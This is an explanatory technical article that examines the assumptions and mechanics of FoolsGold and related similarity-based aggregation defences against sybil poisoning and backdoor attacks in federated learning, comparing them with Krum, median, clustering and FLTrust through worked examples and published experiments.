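# The assumptions behind similarity-based defences against poisoning in federated learning

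## Federated learning, poisoning and the four assumptions

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many devices or organisations hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a list of numerical changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients and sends out a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since photos and typed messages are useful training data but often too private to upload. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple was using it in iOS 13, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

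Because the server never sees the training data, it cannot check whether a client has trained honestly. A client can poison the model by training on falsified data, or by skipping training and sending whatever numbers suit its purpose. Some defences look for poisoning by comparing the clients' updates with one another. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed one called FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates are unusually alike. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh reasoned that accounts controlled by one attacker all push towards the same goal. Their revised version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, appeared at the security conference RAID in 2020. Both versions treat similar updates as a sign of an attack, which depends on four assumptions: a trustworthy server, some honest clients, updates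 that the server can read, and a particular training algorithm.

### One round of training

The server begins each round by picking some of the available clients, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Each client downloads the current model, trains it on local data and returns an update, which is the vector of resulting parameter changes. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round. For training on phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds for a finished model.

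The average is a weighted one:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the vector of model parameters in round $t$, $\Delta_{k,t}$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total across all clients. If there are two clients, one with 300 examples and the other with 100, the first gets three quarters of the weight. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the clients' updates into a single change to the model, and this weighted average is the standard one.

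McMahan and colleagues describe two ways for a client to produce its update. Under FedSGD, the client computes one gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the average error on its data, and the server moves the model the opposite way. Under FedAvg, the client takes many gradient steps on its own copy of the model before sending an update. It splits its data into batches of size $B$ and makes $E$ passes over them, for a total of $E\,n_k/B$ steps. For example, a client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps per update. FedAvg is designed to reduce communication, and in their experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised gradient steps.

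Clients' data may be IID, meaning that every client draws from the same distribution, or non-IID, meaning that the distributions differ. Data on phones is non-IID, because one person's photos do not represent everyone's. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining feature of federated learning and showed that training can still work. The distribution of data across clients matters just as much for defence, because it determines how much honest updates differ from one another.

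### Poisoned updates and sybils

Avent and colleagues divide attacks by goal. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model bad at everything. A targeted attack makes it wrong on chosen inputs and leaves its other behaviour intact, so users have less reason to notice. FoolsGold deals with targeted attacks, and Fung and colleagues consider two of them.

In label-flipping, the attacker gives ordinary examples of one class the label of another, leaving the images unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to the training examples and relabels them, so that the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Fung and colleagues used a single white pixel in the corner of an image. The trigger can also be part of the scene. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) edits photographs so that a person seems to wear black sunglasses.

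*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that with many clients, averaging cancels most of a naive lone attacker's contribution, and the backdoor soon disappears from the shared model. The attacker can get round this by multiplying the poisoned update before sending it, or by joining several times using sybils, which are clients that look separate but that one attacker controls. Fung and colleagues set the first method aside because defences that check the size of updates already exist. A service can try to keep sybils out with CAPTCHAs or keys tied to physical devices, but the RAID version of their paper assumes that these checks are absent or that the attacker can get past them.

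The term "Byzantine client" comes from distributed computing and describes a client that may send anything, through malice or a fault such as a crash. Sybils that send poisoned updates are Byzantine clients, but Byzantine clients need not be controlled by the same person or share a goal. Defences against Byzantine clients therefore depend on how many there are, while FoolsGold depends on signs of a shared goal.

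Fung and colleagues open their 2018 paper with a small experiment that shows how little an attacker may need. They trained a simple softmax classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest clients, each holding all the examples of one digit and no others. In each of 3,000 training rounds, every client took one step on 50 randomly chosen examples. They then repeated the run with one sybil and again with two, each holding images of the digit 1 labelled as 7.

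| | No attack | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s classified as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| 1s classified correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two sybils among twelve clients caused the model to misclassify nearly all 1s, while accuracy on the other nine digits barely changed. Only one of the ten honest clients held any 1s, so the sybils made up a sixth of all clients but two thirds of those with images of 1s. A softmax classifier trained on the same kind of image under two labels learns roughly the proportion in which the labels occur, and it predicts the more frequent one. With one sybil against one honest client, the test images split about evenly between the two labels, but with two sybils nearly all of them receive the false label.

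The weights $n_k/n$ offer no protection here because, as Fung and colleagues point out, an attacker can inflate its example count by generating data or copying examples it already has.

### Aggregation rules that depend on a bound

Before FoolsGold, the main defence against Byzantine clients was to replace the average with an aggregation rule that is harder to manipulate. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client. A client that knows what the others will send can cancel their contribution and set the result to any vector it chooses. The same is true of any rule that sums the updates with fixed non-zero weights.

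Krum picks a single client update that has close neighbours, instead of averaging all the updates. With $n$ clients of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, the server sums the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then applies the update with the lowest total to the model. The sum must include only near neighbours. If it included all the other updates, some attackers could send distant vectors to shift the group's centre, and an accomplice could place its update exactly there to be selected. The proof for Krum requires $2f+2<n$.

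Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it wastes less of the honest clients' work than Krum does. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether it was provably robust, but practitioners came to prefer it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end, then averages the rest.

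Suppose that each update is a single number, that four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and that one attacker sends 50. The average is 10.84. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops one value at each end. Krum with $f=1$ scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.02, while the attacker's score is above 4,700. If three of the five clients are instead attackers who all send 50, and the honest clients send 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 50 and the trimmed mean is 33.7. Krum also selects 50, because each attacker has two identical neighbours and therefore a score of zero.

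Bareilles and colleagues show that a rule of this type can guarantee a bounded error only if honest clients outnumber Byzantine ones ($n>2f$). If two groups of equal size send different vectors, the server cannot tell from the vectors which group is honest. The rules differ in what the operator must know beforehand. Krum requires the number $f$, and the trimmed mean requires a $\beta$ at least as large as the true fraction of attackers. The median has no such setting, although Yin and colleagues' guarantee for it still requires that fraction to be below one half. Fung and colleagues put Multi-Krum's limit at 33 per cent attackers, which seems too low. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives $f<(n-2)/2$ for the original method, just under half, and adapts it to reach $f<n/2$.

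Fung and colleagues consider the exact threshold less important than its existence. If accounts are easy to create, an attacker can create enough of them to cross any threshold.

The MNIST experiment also shows that an honest majority may not be enough. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution around the true gradient. Yin and colleagues' test fits that assumption, because they split MNIST at random over 40 machines. With 5 per cent of the machines Byzantine, the median kept accuracy at 87.2 per cent, against 76.8 for the plain average and 88.0 without an attack. When each client holds only one digit, the honest updates lie far apart while the sybils' updates lie close together. In their RAID tests, Fung and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of sybils, but it still threw out honest clients because it favours updates that lie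 close together. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of sybils grew, in a test where honest clients were always the majority, with ten of them against at most nine sybils.

### The four assumptions

The first assumption in both papers concerns the server. Fung and colleagues assume, without argument, that it is "uncompromised and is not malicious". This is a common condition of the setting. Blanchard and colleagues also take their server to be reliable, and McMahan and colleagues concede that clients must place some trust in it. The assumption matters because the server computes the similarities and sets the weights, and Avent and colleagues note that an adversary who controls it can easily carry out both targeted and untargeted attacks. Comparing clients' updates cannot confirm or refute the assumption, because it is about the server's operator.

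The assumption about honest clients, in the 2018 wording, is that "some number of honest clients" take part and hold data that opposes the attacker's goal. Every class in the model must appear in the data of at least one honest client, though different clients may cover different classes. The RAID version keeps this requirement and refers to honest clients with unpoisoned data. According to both papers, if no honest client had data for a class, the model could learn nothing true about that class, so no defence that works on contributions could help. This requirement is much weaker than an honest majority, and it sets no limit on the number of sybils. It is also hard to verify, since the server cannot look at anyone's data.

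The 2018 paper also assumes that the server is "able to observe any individual client's model update at each iteration". That rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The RAID version explains that a defence on the server cannot work by observing malicious updates if something hides them. The condition still applies in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey of attacks and defences by Raj, Gupta and colleagues, which lists reading clients' updates among the things a server can do when there is no secure aggregation. Unlike a client's honesty, the server's access to individual updates is a design decision, so whoever builds the system knows whether the assumption holds. Fung and colleagues also assume that the attacker's sybils can see the shared model change from round to round but never another client's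 update.

Each paper states the remaining assumption in one sentence: "We assume SGD as the optimization algorithm in this paper." SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small batch of examples instead of the full dataset. The stated reason is that SGD can train many kinds of model, including deep networks. The 2018 paper adds that SGD makes the defender's task harder. With full gradients, an update is a fixed function of the data and the current model, so sybils with identical data would send identical updates and be easy to detect. With random batches, the updates of these sybils vary from one round to the next, as do those of honest clients. The assumption applies only to honest clients, since a sybil may send any vector without running SGD.

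The RAID version also requires synchronous training, on the grounds that most other attacks and defences in the field assume it too. The 2018 paper describes synchronous rounds as part of the standard setting but does not list them as a condition. In a synchronous round, every client starts from the same model, so a difference between two updates comes from the clients' data and their choice of batches. In an asynchronous system, the server applies each update as it arrives, so two clients with the same data may send different updates because they started from different models.

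## How update similarity becomes a weight

In every round, FoolsGold gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the client's update by it. A client whose updates are unlike anyone else's keeps a weight of 1, but the weight can fall to 0 if another client's updates are nearly the same. Every step relies on the server being honest, since the clients see only the new model and cannot check the weights.

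### Comparing the clients

The server first adds up everything that each client has sent. After $T$ rounds, the update history of client $i$ is

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

Fung and colleagues compare histories because sybils' single updates vary with the random differences between batches, and these differences tend to cancel in the sum. Suppose a model has two parameters. One sybil sends (1, 2) and then (1, −2), and another sends the same two updates in the opposite order. Their updates have a cosine similarity of −0.6 in each round, but both histories add up to (2, 0), so their similarity is 1.

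This step relies on two of the four assumptions. One is that the server can read individual updates, which it must do to keep a separate sum for each client. The other is that clients train with SGD, which matters because the case for summing is that each update is a noisy step towards the client's own objective. The server must also recognise returning clients, and Fung and colleagues point out that sybils could leave and rejoin to avoid being recognised.

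The server then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of histories:

$$cs_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the length of updates. If an attacker multiplies one of two identical updates by ten, the Euclidean distance between them becomes large, but their cosine similarity is still 1. Honest updates also differ in length for harmless reasons, such as different learning rates. Fung and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker cannot change an update's direction without weakening the attack. In the RAID version, they say only that the direction indicates the update's objective. The weaker claim is safer because sybils can add noise vectors that cancel out across the group, changing every update's direction while leaving the combined attack intact.

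To counter such noise, FoolsGold can restrict the comparison to what Fung and colleagues call indicative features, the parameters that matter to the model's predictions. In an MNIST classifier, for example, many parameters correspond to pixels in the black background, and a sybil can alter them without weakening the attack. The server measures importance by the size of the parameters in the model's output layer, normalised across the classes. It can then either ignore parameters below a threshold or scale each one by its importance.

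For deep networks, the server compares only the output layer, where a parameter's size translates directly into its effect on the predicted probabilities. The comparison ignores most of the 727,000 parameters in SqueezeNet, one of the tested networks.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 50 clients there are 1,225 pairs, and Fung and colleagues' unoptimised Python code ran the whole algorithm in under 1.5 seconds.

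### From similarity to weight

For each client, the server finds the highest similarity to any other client:

$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}$$

One close match makes a client suspect, even if it differs from all the other clients. Sybils could more easily evade a test based on average similarity, since a pair of them among many honest clients would have a low average.

An honest client may happen to resemble the sybils, particularly if it holds data for the class they are targeting. The next step, which Fung and colleagues call pardoning, protects such clients. Sybils usually resemble each other more than they resemble an honest client, so their highest similarity is larger than the honest client's. Whenever $v_j > v_i$, the server reduces the similarity that counts against client $i$:

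$$cs_{ij} \leftarrow cs_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

The reduction works in one direction only. It lowers the honest client's score and leaves the sybil's score as it was. The server then takes each client's highest remaining similarity and subtracts it from 1:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}$$

Next it divides all the results by the largest one:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i}{\max_k \alpha_k}$$

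Fung and colleagues justify the division by assuming that at least one client is honest and so deserves full weight. The division also keeps FoolsGold from slowing down training when nobody is attacking. If every client has a highest similarity of 0.3, each starts with a weight of 0.7 and ends with a weight of 1. But it also gives at least one client full weight when all of them are sybils.

Even very similar sybils rarely reach a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so each still has a small positive weight at this point. An attacker could make up for the small weights by adding more sybils. The last step therefore pushes low values down to 0 and high values up to 1, using the logit function:

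$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ controls how steeply the weight changes between the two. Finally, the server applies the weighted updates to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

FoolsGold computes the weights from clients' update histories but applies them only to the current round's updates, so it does not undo what a client contributed before its weight fell. It leaves out the factor $n_k/n$ used in ordinary averaging, so an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating how many examples it holds.

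### An example with five clients

Suppose there are three honest clients, A, B and C, and two sybils. The sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to A. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, and $\kappa$ is 1.

| | A | B | C | Each sybil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Highest similarity after pardoning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Subtracted from 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
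| Divided by the largest value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| After the logit | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ | −2.33 |
| Final weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pardoning reduces A's similarity to the sybils from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.04, so A's closest neighbours are now B and C. This doesn't change the outcome here, because without pardoning A would have a value of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 before the logit, which is still enough for full weight.

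If A resembled the sybils more closely, with a similarity of 0.7, A would lose all its weight without pardoning. Pardoning lowers the similarity to 0.52 and leaves A with a weight of 0.65.

The example also shows why the server uses the highest similarity. Each sybil's average similarity to the other four clients is only 0.34, so both sybils would keep full weight if the server used averages.

Pardoning cannot help two honest clients that resemble each other, because their highest similarities are equal and the ratio $v_i/v_j$ is 1. If the pair at 0.95 were two honest clinics with very similar patients, they would also get a weight of 0.

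### Removing one part at a time

Fung and colleagues tested the history, pardoning and the logit by switching off one at a time, in a setting where that component should be necessary. To test the history, they used five sybils on MNIST whose data was 80 per cent poisoned, with a batch size of one to make the updates as erratic as possible. To test the logit, they used 990 sybils and ten honest clients on MNIST.

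The pardoning test used KDDCup, a network traffic dataset with 23 classes. Sybils labelled five kinds of malicious traffic as "Normal". The attack rate below is the share of targeted examples that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. All figures are percentages.

| Part removed | | Test error | Attack rate | Error on the attacker's chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | With | 13.6 | 0.26 | 13.2 |
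| | Without | 17.8 | 35.3 | 12.3 |
| Pardoning | With | 4.1 | 0.57 | 19.7 |
| | Without | 19.8 | 0 | 99.9 |
| Logit | With | 15.6 | 0.18 | 17.1 |
| | Without | 47.3 | 92.9 | 19.1 |

Without the history, the model misclassified about a third of the targeted digits. Most of the evidence for using histories comes from this test, because Fung and colleagues ran their main experiments with the history and the feature filter switched off.

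Without pardoning, the attack failed, but the model became almost useless on normal traffic. One honest client held all the "Normal" examples, and FoolsGold evidently excluded it along with the sybils. Because that class makes up about a fifth of the data, its loss accounts for nearly all of the rise in overall error. The attack rate of zero does not show that the defence worked, since a model that has not learned to recognise "Normal" traffic is unlikely to classify malicious traffic as "Normal".

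The logit result is consistent with the five-client example, where each sybil has a weight of 0.056 before the logit is applied. At that weight, 990 sybils would have as much combined influence as about 55 clients with full weight, against only ten honest ones.

### The cut-offs and the confidence parameter

The logit step creates two cut-offs. Write $x$ for a client's value after division by the maximum. With $\kappa = 1$, the client gets full weight if

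$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + 0.5 \geq 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \geq \frac{e^{0.5}}{1+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

It gets no weight if

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + 0.5 \leq 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \leq \frac{1}{1+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.38$$

If we ignore the division, $x$ is 1 minus the client's highest similarity after pardoning. A client therefore keeps full weight up to a similarity of about 0.38, gets half weight at 0.5, and gets no weight at about 0.62 or above.

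The division makes the rule more lenient when all the clients are somewhat alike. If the largest value before the division is $m$, the cut-offs move to $1 - 0.62m$ and $1 - 0.38m$. In the five-client example, $m$ is 0.9 and the cut-offs are 0.44 and 0.66. If the most distinctive client has a similarity of 0.5 to another client, $m$ is 0.5 and the cut-offs rise to 0.69 and 0.81. The similarity a client can have before FoolsGold reduces its weight therefore depends on the most distinctive client present.

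The appendix to both versions of the paper gives general bounds for any $\kappa$, which its convergence proof relies on. According to the appendix, honest clients keep full weight if their similarity is at most $1/(1+e^{0.5\kappa})$, and sybils lose all weight at $1/(1+e^{-0.5\kappa})$. (The surrounding text says that sybils lose their weight when their similarity is "below" the second bound, but the argument only works if it is above.)

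The printed algorithm gives different values for the same two points. The weight starts to fall from its maximum at a similarity of $1/(1+e^{1/\kappa - 0.5})$ and reaches zero at $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, which does not depend on $\kappa$.

| $\kappa$ | Full weight up to (algorithm) | Full weight up to (appendix) | No weight from (algorithm) | No weight from (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
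| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The algorithm and the appendix agree only at $\kappa = 1$. In the algorithm, a larger $\kappa$ narrows the range in which clients get partial weight, but in the appendix it widens it. The appendix would be correct for a slightly different formula, $\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$.

Fung and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$ in their experiments, so the mismatch does not affect their results. It would affect anyone who followed their suggestion to adjust $\kappa$ to the distribution of the clients' data. An operator might raise $\kappa$ to 2, expecting a client with a similarity of 0.7 to keep a little weight, but the algorithm would still give it none.

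### Similarity as a reason for trust

Under Krum and the clustering-based rules, similarity is a reason to trust a client. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) describes a rule that uses the same measure as FoolsGold. The server computes the cosine distance, $1 - cs_{ij}$, between the current updates of every pair of clients. It starts with each client in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members until two groups remain. It then averages the updates in the larger group and discards the rest.

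This rule keeps the attackers when applied to the five clients above. The two sybils merge first, at a distance of 0.05. A joins them next, at 0.8, because it is closer to them than to B or C. All the remaining distances are 0.9, so the final merge depends on how the software breaks ties, but the larger group always contains A and both sybils. The sybils make up either half or two thirds of that group, even though most of the five clients are honest.

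Krum makes the same mistake here. If all updates have length 1, the squared distance between any two is $2(1-cs_{ij})$. With $f=1$, the largest value its guarantee allows for five clients, each sybil's update scores 1.7, compared with 3.2 for A's and 3.6 for B's and C's. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it applies a sybil's update to the model. Its guarantee does not cover this case because there are two attackers and the honest updates do not come from the same distribution.

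Whether similarity should count for or against a client depends on the data. Honest updates point in roughly the same direction when the data is IID, so an outlier is suspicious. With non-IID data, the updates most similar to each other may well be the attacker's, as in the one-digit MNIST tests.

Li and colleagues tested IID and non-IID data with 20 clients, each sending one gradient per round to the aggregation rule. Without any attack, Krum reached 67.5 per cent accuracy on IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On strongly non-IID data it reached 10 per cent, no better than guessing, while the plain average reached 81.2 per cent and clustering 79.4. Clustering gave little protection when five of the 20 clients flipped their labels, with 66.4 per cent accuracy on the non-IID data against 68.0 for the plain average.

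Because cosine similarity ignores length, clustering needs a separate defence against oversized updates. Li and colleagues shorten any update longer than the median length seen so far. This raised accuracy on IID MNIST from 10.3 to 97.0 per cent under an attack that sends greatly enlarged updates.

*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) also combines cosine distance with a limit on update length. It uses cosine instead of Euclidean distance in Krum and two related rules, and applies each rule to each layer of the network separately, because otherwise the layers with the most parameters dominate the distances, regardless of their importance to the model. These changes improved accuracy by up to 16 per cent. The new rules still favour updates with close neighbours, so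 using cosine similarity does not determine whether a rule trusts or suspects similar updates.

A server can use FoolsGold and Multi-Krum together. Fung and colleagues attacked an MNIST model with five sybils and, at the same time, a lone attacker who sent an update pointing straight at a poisoned model. Accuracy was 69.9 per cent with FoolsGold, which cannot detect a lone attacker, and 77.8 per cent with Multi-Krum set to expect one attacker. Using both raised it to 91.6 per cent, with Multi-Krum removing the lone attacker and FoolsGold dealing with the sybils.

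### Similarity to a trusted update

A server that holds some clean data does not need to compare clients with one another. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small root dataset, trains on it in every round as a client would, and uses the resulting update as a reference. Around 100 examples can be enough, so people can gather and label them by hand.

If $\Delta_0$ is the server's own update, the trust score of client $i$ is

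$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the two updates, with negative values set to 0. Without that floor, an update pointing away from the reference would enter the average with a negative weight. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

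The rescaling stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending a large update. It also enlarges short updates, which Cao and colleagues consider more likely to be honest. The server leaves its own update out of the average because the root dataset is small and may differ from the clients' data.

Suppose A, B and C have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the reference, and both sybils have −0.2. The honest clients then receive 42, 33 and 25 per cent of the total weight, and the sybils receive none. The sybils' similarity of 0.95 to each other does not affect these weights. Two honest clients with nearly identical data would therefore keep their weight under FLTrust, as long as both their updates resembled the reference.

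Like FoolsGold, FLTrust needs an honest server that can read individual updates. Unlike FoolsGold, it also needs a root dataset that is free of poison and reasonably similar to the clients' data as a whole. To prove a bound on the final model's error, Cao and colleagues make the stronger assumption, among others, that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. The bound holds for any number of malicious clients and tightens as the root dataset grows.

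In the FLTrust paper's experiments, models trained with FLTrust were as accurate as models trained by ordinary averaging without an attack, even when 40 to 60 per cent of the clients were malicious and had tailored their updates to the defence. However, the formula does not penalise an attacker for using many clients. In the example, 100 sybils, each with a similarity of only 0.1 to the reference, would together hold 89 per cent of the total weight.

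## Whether attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do

The four assumptions let the server measure how similar the clients' updates are. Treating high similarity as evidence of an attack also requires what Fung and colleagues call their key assumption, that when sybils carry out targeted poisoning, their updates are "more similar than the expected similarity found between honest clients".

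FoolsGold judges each client by its closest match, so it can fail even when sybils are more alike on average than honest clients. If $\kappa = 1$ and we ignore the division by the largest value, the two cut-offs require every sybil to have a similarity of at least 0.62 to some other client, and every honest client to have no similarity above 0.38 after pardoning. Part of the attack gets through if a sybil falls below 0.62, and the model loses part of an honest client's contribution if that client exceeds 0.38.

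These limits also depend on which other clients take part, because of the division. The table shows four cases with ten honest clients. Any similarity not listed is 0.1.

| Case | Honest clients' weights | Attackers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients at 0.7 to each other, two sybils at 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine honest clients at 0.7 to each other, the tenth at 0.1, two sybils at 0.95 | 0 for the nine, 1 for the tenth | 0 |
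| Honest clients at 0.7 to each other, a lone attacker at 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest clients at 0.7 to each other, a lone attacker also at 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the largest value before the division is 0.3, so the division raises every honest client's weight to 1. In the second, the tenth client raises the largest value to about 0.99, and the other nine lose all their weight although they are less alike than the sybils. In the third, the attacker is the most distinctive client and becomes the only one with any influence.

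### Honest clients with overlapping data

Fung and colleagues accept that FoolsGold depends on clients holding sufficiently different data, and that real data may overlap more than in their main experiments. To test this, they ran five sybils against ten honest clients on MNIST and on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs that they limited to the ten people who appear most often. The sybils tried to make the model classify examples of class 0 as class 1.

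The experiment varied the overlap between clients' data from 0 to 100 per cent in five steps. Each honest client held a single class at 0 per cent, a uniform sample of all ten classes at 100 per cent, and a mixture of the two in between. The experimenters built each sybil's data the same way, then relabelled all its 0s as 1s. A sybil's data was therefore entirely poisoned at 0 per cent overlap and about 10 per cent poisoned at 100 per cent.

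Fung and colleagues tested 25 combinations of five settings for the honest clients and five for the sybils. The attack rate on MNIST was 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in every combination. On VGGFace2 it ranged from 0 to 1.2 per cent, although their text gives the maximum as "less than 1%". Even honest clients with uniform samples sent somewhat different updates, which Fung and colleagues attribute to the random batches.

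These are good results against the sybils, but they are weaker evidence that honest clients are safe from exclusion. The attack rate would be just as low if FoolsGold had also excluded some honest clients, as it did on KDDCup when pardoning was off, and the grid of results does not include accuracy. In every run, all ten honest clients had the same proportion of common data, which is the first case in the table above. The second case, where some honest clients have overlapping data and others do not, is likely in practice. For example, several general hospitals might train a model with one specialist clinic.

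FoolsGold did produce false positives in tests with a single attacker. On KDDCup, it penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker, and the model became worse at recognising that client's traffic. In the 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues report a similar result on MNIST, where one client added the white-pixel trigger to its images and labelled them all as 7s. The attack rate was 0, but accuracy fell below 80 per cent because the model rarely predicted 7.

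Pardoning probably explains both. It helps an honest client only if the attacker it resembles is even more similar to another client, and a lone attacker may have no such match. In the five-client example, client A had a similarity of 0.7 to the two sybils, and pardoning saved most of its weight. If one of those sybils left, A and the remaining attacker would both get a weight of 0.

An attacker could also cause false positives deliberately. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) considers an attack called Mimic, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. The copies are hard to detect because they contain nothing false. Under FoolsGold, the honest client and all the copies would have a similarity of 1 to one another, so pardoning would not help the honest client and its weight would be 0. If only that client had data for some class, the model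 would lose the class. Fung and colleagues assume that sybils cannot see other clients' updates, which rules out exact copying, but an attacker with data much like the victim's could still come close.

### A lone attacker

The premise is about similarity between attackers, so it does not help against a single attacker. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold performed worst in this situation, and other researchers later found the same in their tests.

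McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, tested ten aggregation rules on IID data with ten clients, one of them malicious. The attacker put a small white square on all its images of one class and gave them a false label. In a second version, the attacker also checked each new global model for signs that its last update had taken effect, and if it found few, it kept its next update closer to the previous global model. The table shows the percentage of images with the square to which the finished model gave the attacker's false label.

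| | Fashion-MNIST, plain attack | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, plain attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.2 | – | 50.6 | – |
| FoolsGold | 98.8 | 98.6 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4 | 99.2 | 1.4 | 83.0 |

FoolsGold made almost no difference. Accuracy on clean images was also within 1.3 percentage points of its value under plain averaging, which suggests that FoolsGold gave all ten clients similar weights, as in the fourth case above. Most of the attacker's data was unpoisoned and came from the same distribution as everyone else's, so its updates probably resembled the other clients' updates.

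The number of attackers is the main reason this result differs from the grid, where FoolsGold stopped nearly every attack on IID data. The grid's five sybils closely matched each other, while McGaughey and colleagues' single attacker had only honest clients to resemble.

A lone attacker who does stand out can do more damage. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested FoolsGold on federated graph neural networks, which learn from data structured as nodes and links. With one malicious client, the backdoor attack succeeded and the model also failed at its original task. The paper's hypothesis is that FoolsGold gave the attacker a higher weight than the honest clients, which is the third case in the table of weights.

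Fung and colleagues recommend leaving lone attackers to Multi-Krum. The combination worked in their test, but the lone attacker there did not disguise its update, which was easy to tell apart from honest ones. In McGaughey and colleagues' tests, Multi-Krum stopped the plain attack but not the adaptive one, even when given the correct number of attackers. They did not test the two rules together, but the combination is unlikely to stop the adaptive attack, since that attack defeated each rule separately. The combination is also poorly suited to non-IID data, because Multi-Krum tends to discard honest clients when data is non-IID.

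### Sybils with a common goal

Fung and colleagues divide sybils into three types by where their updates come from. Clones train on identical datasets, and act-alikes train on different ones. Clowns send artificial updates instead of training on a dataset.

They claim protection only against targeted poisoning by sybils that stay in the system throughout training, and the evidence for this is strong. With five sybils on MNIST, they tried every combination of a true digit and a false label, and the highest attack rate was 2 per cent. Training on small batches makes the sybils' updates more erratic, but it helped the attacker in only one test, on Amazon, a set of product reviews with 10,000 features per example. The attack rate there reached 4.76 per cent with a batch size of one.

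In the backdoor tests, FoolsGold withstood up to nine sybils, each holding its own random subset of MNIST with the trigger added. The sybils still resembled each other despite their different images, because they were all training the model to associate the same pixel with the digit 7. Fung and colleagues also let sybils mix their poisoned data with correctly labelled examples, or with examples from a second attack that relabelled 4s as 9s. The average attack rate never exceeded 0.3 per cent, with poisoned shares from 20 to 80 per cent.

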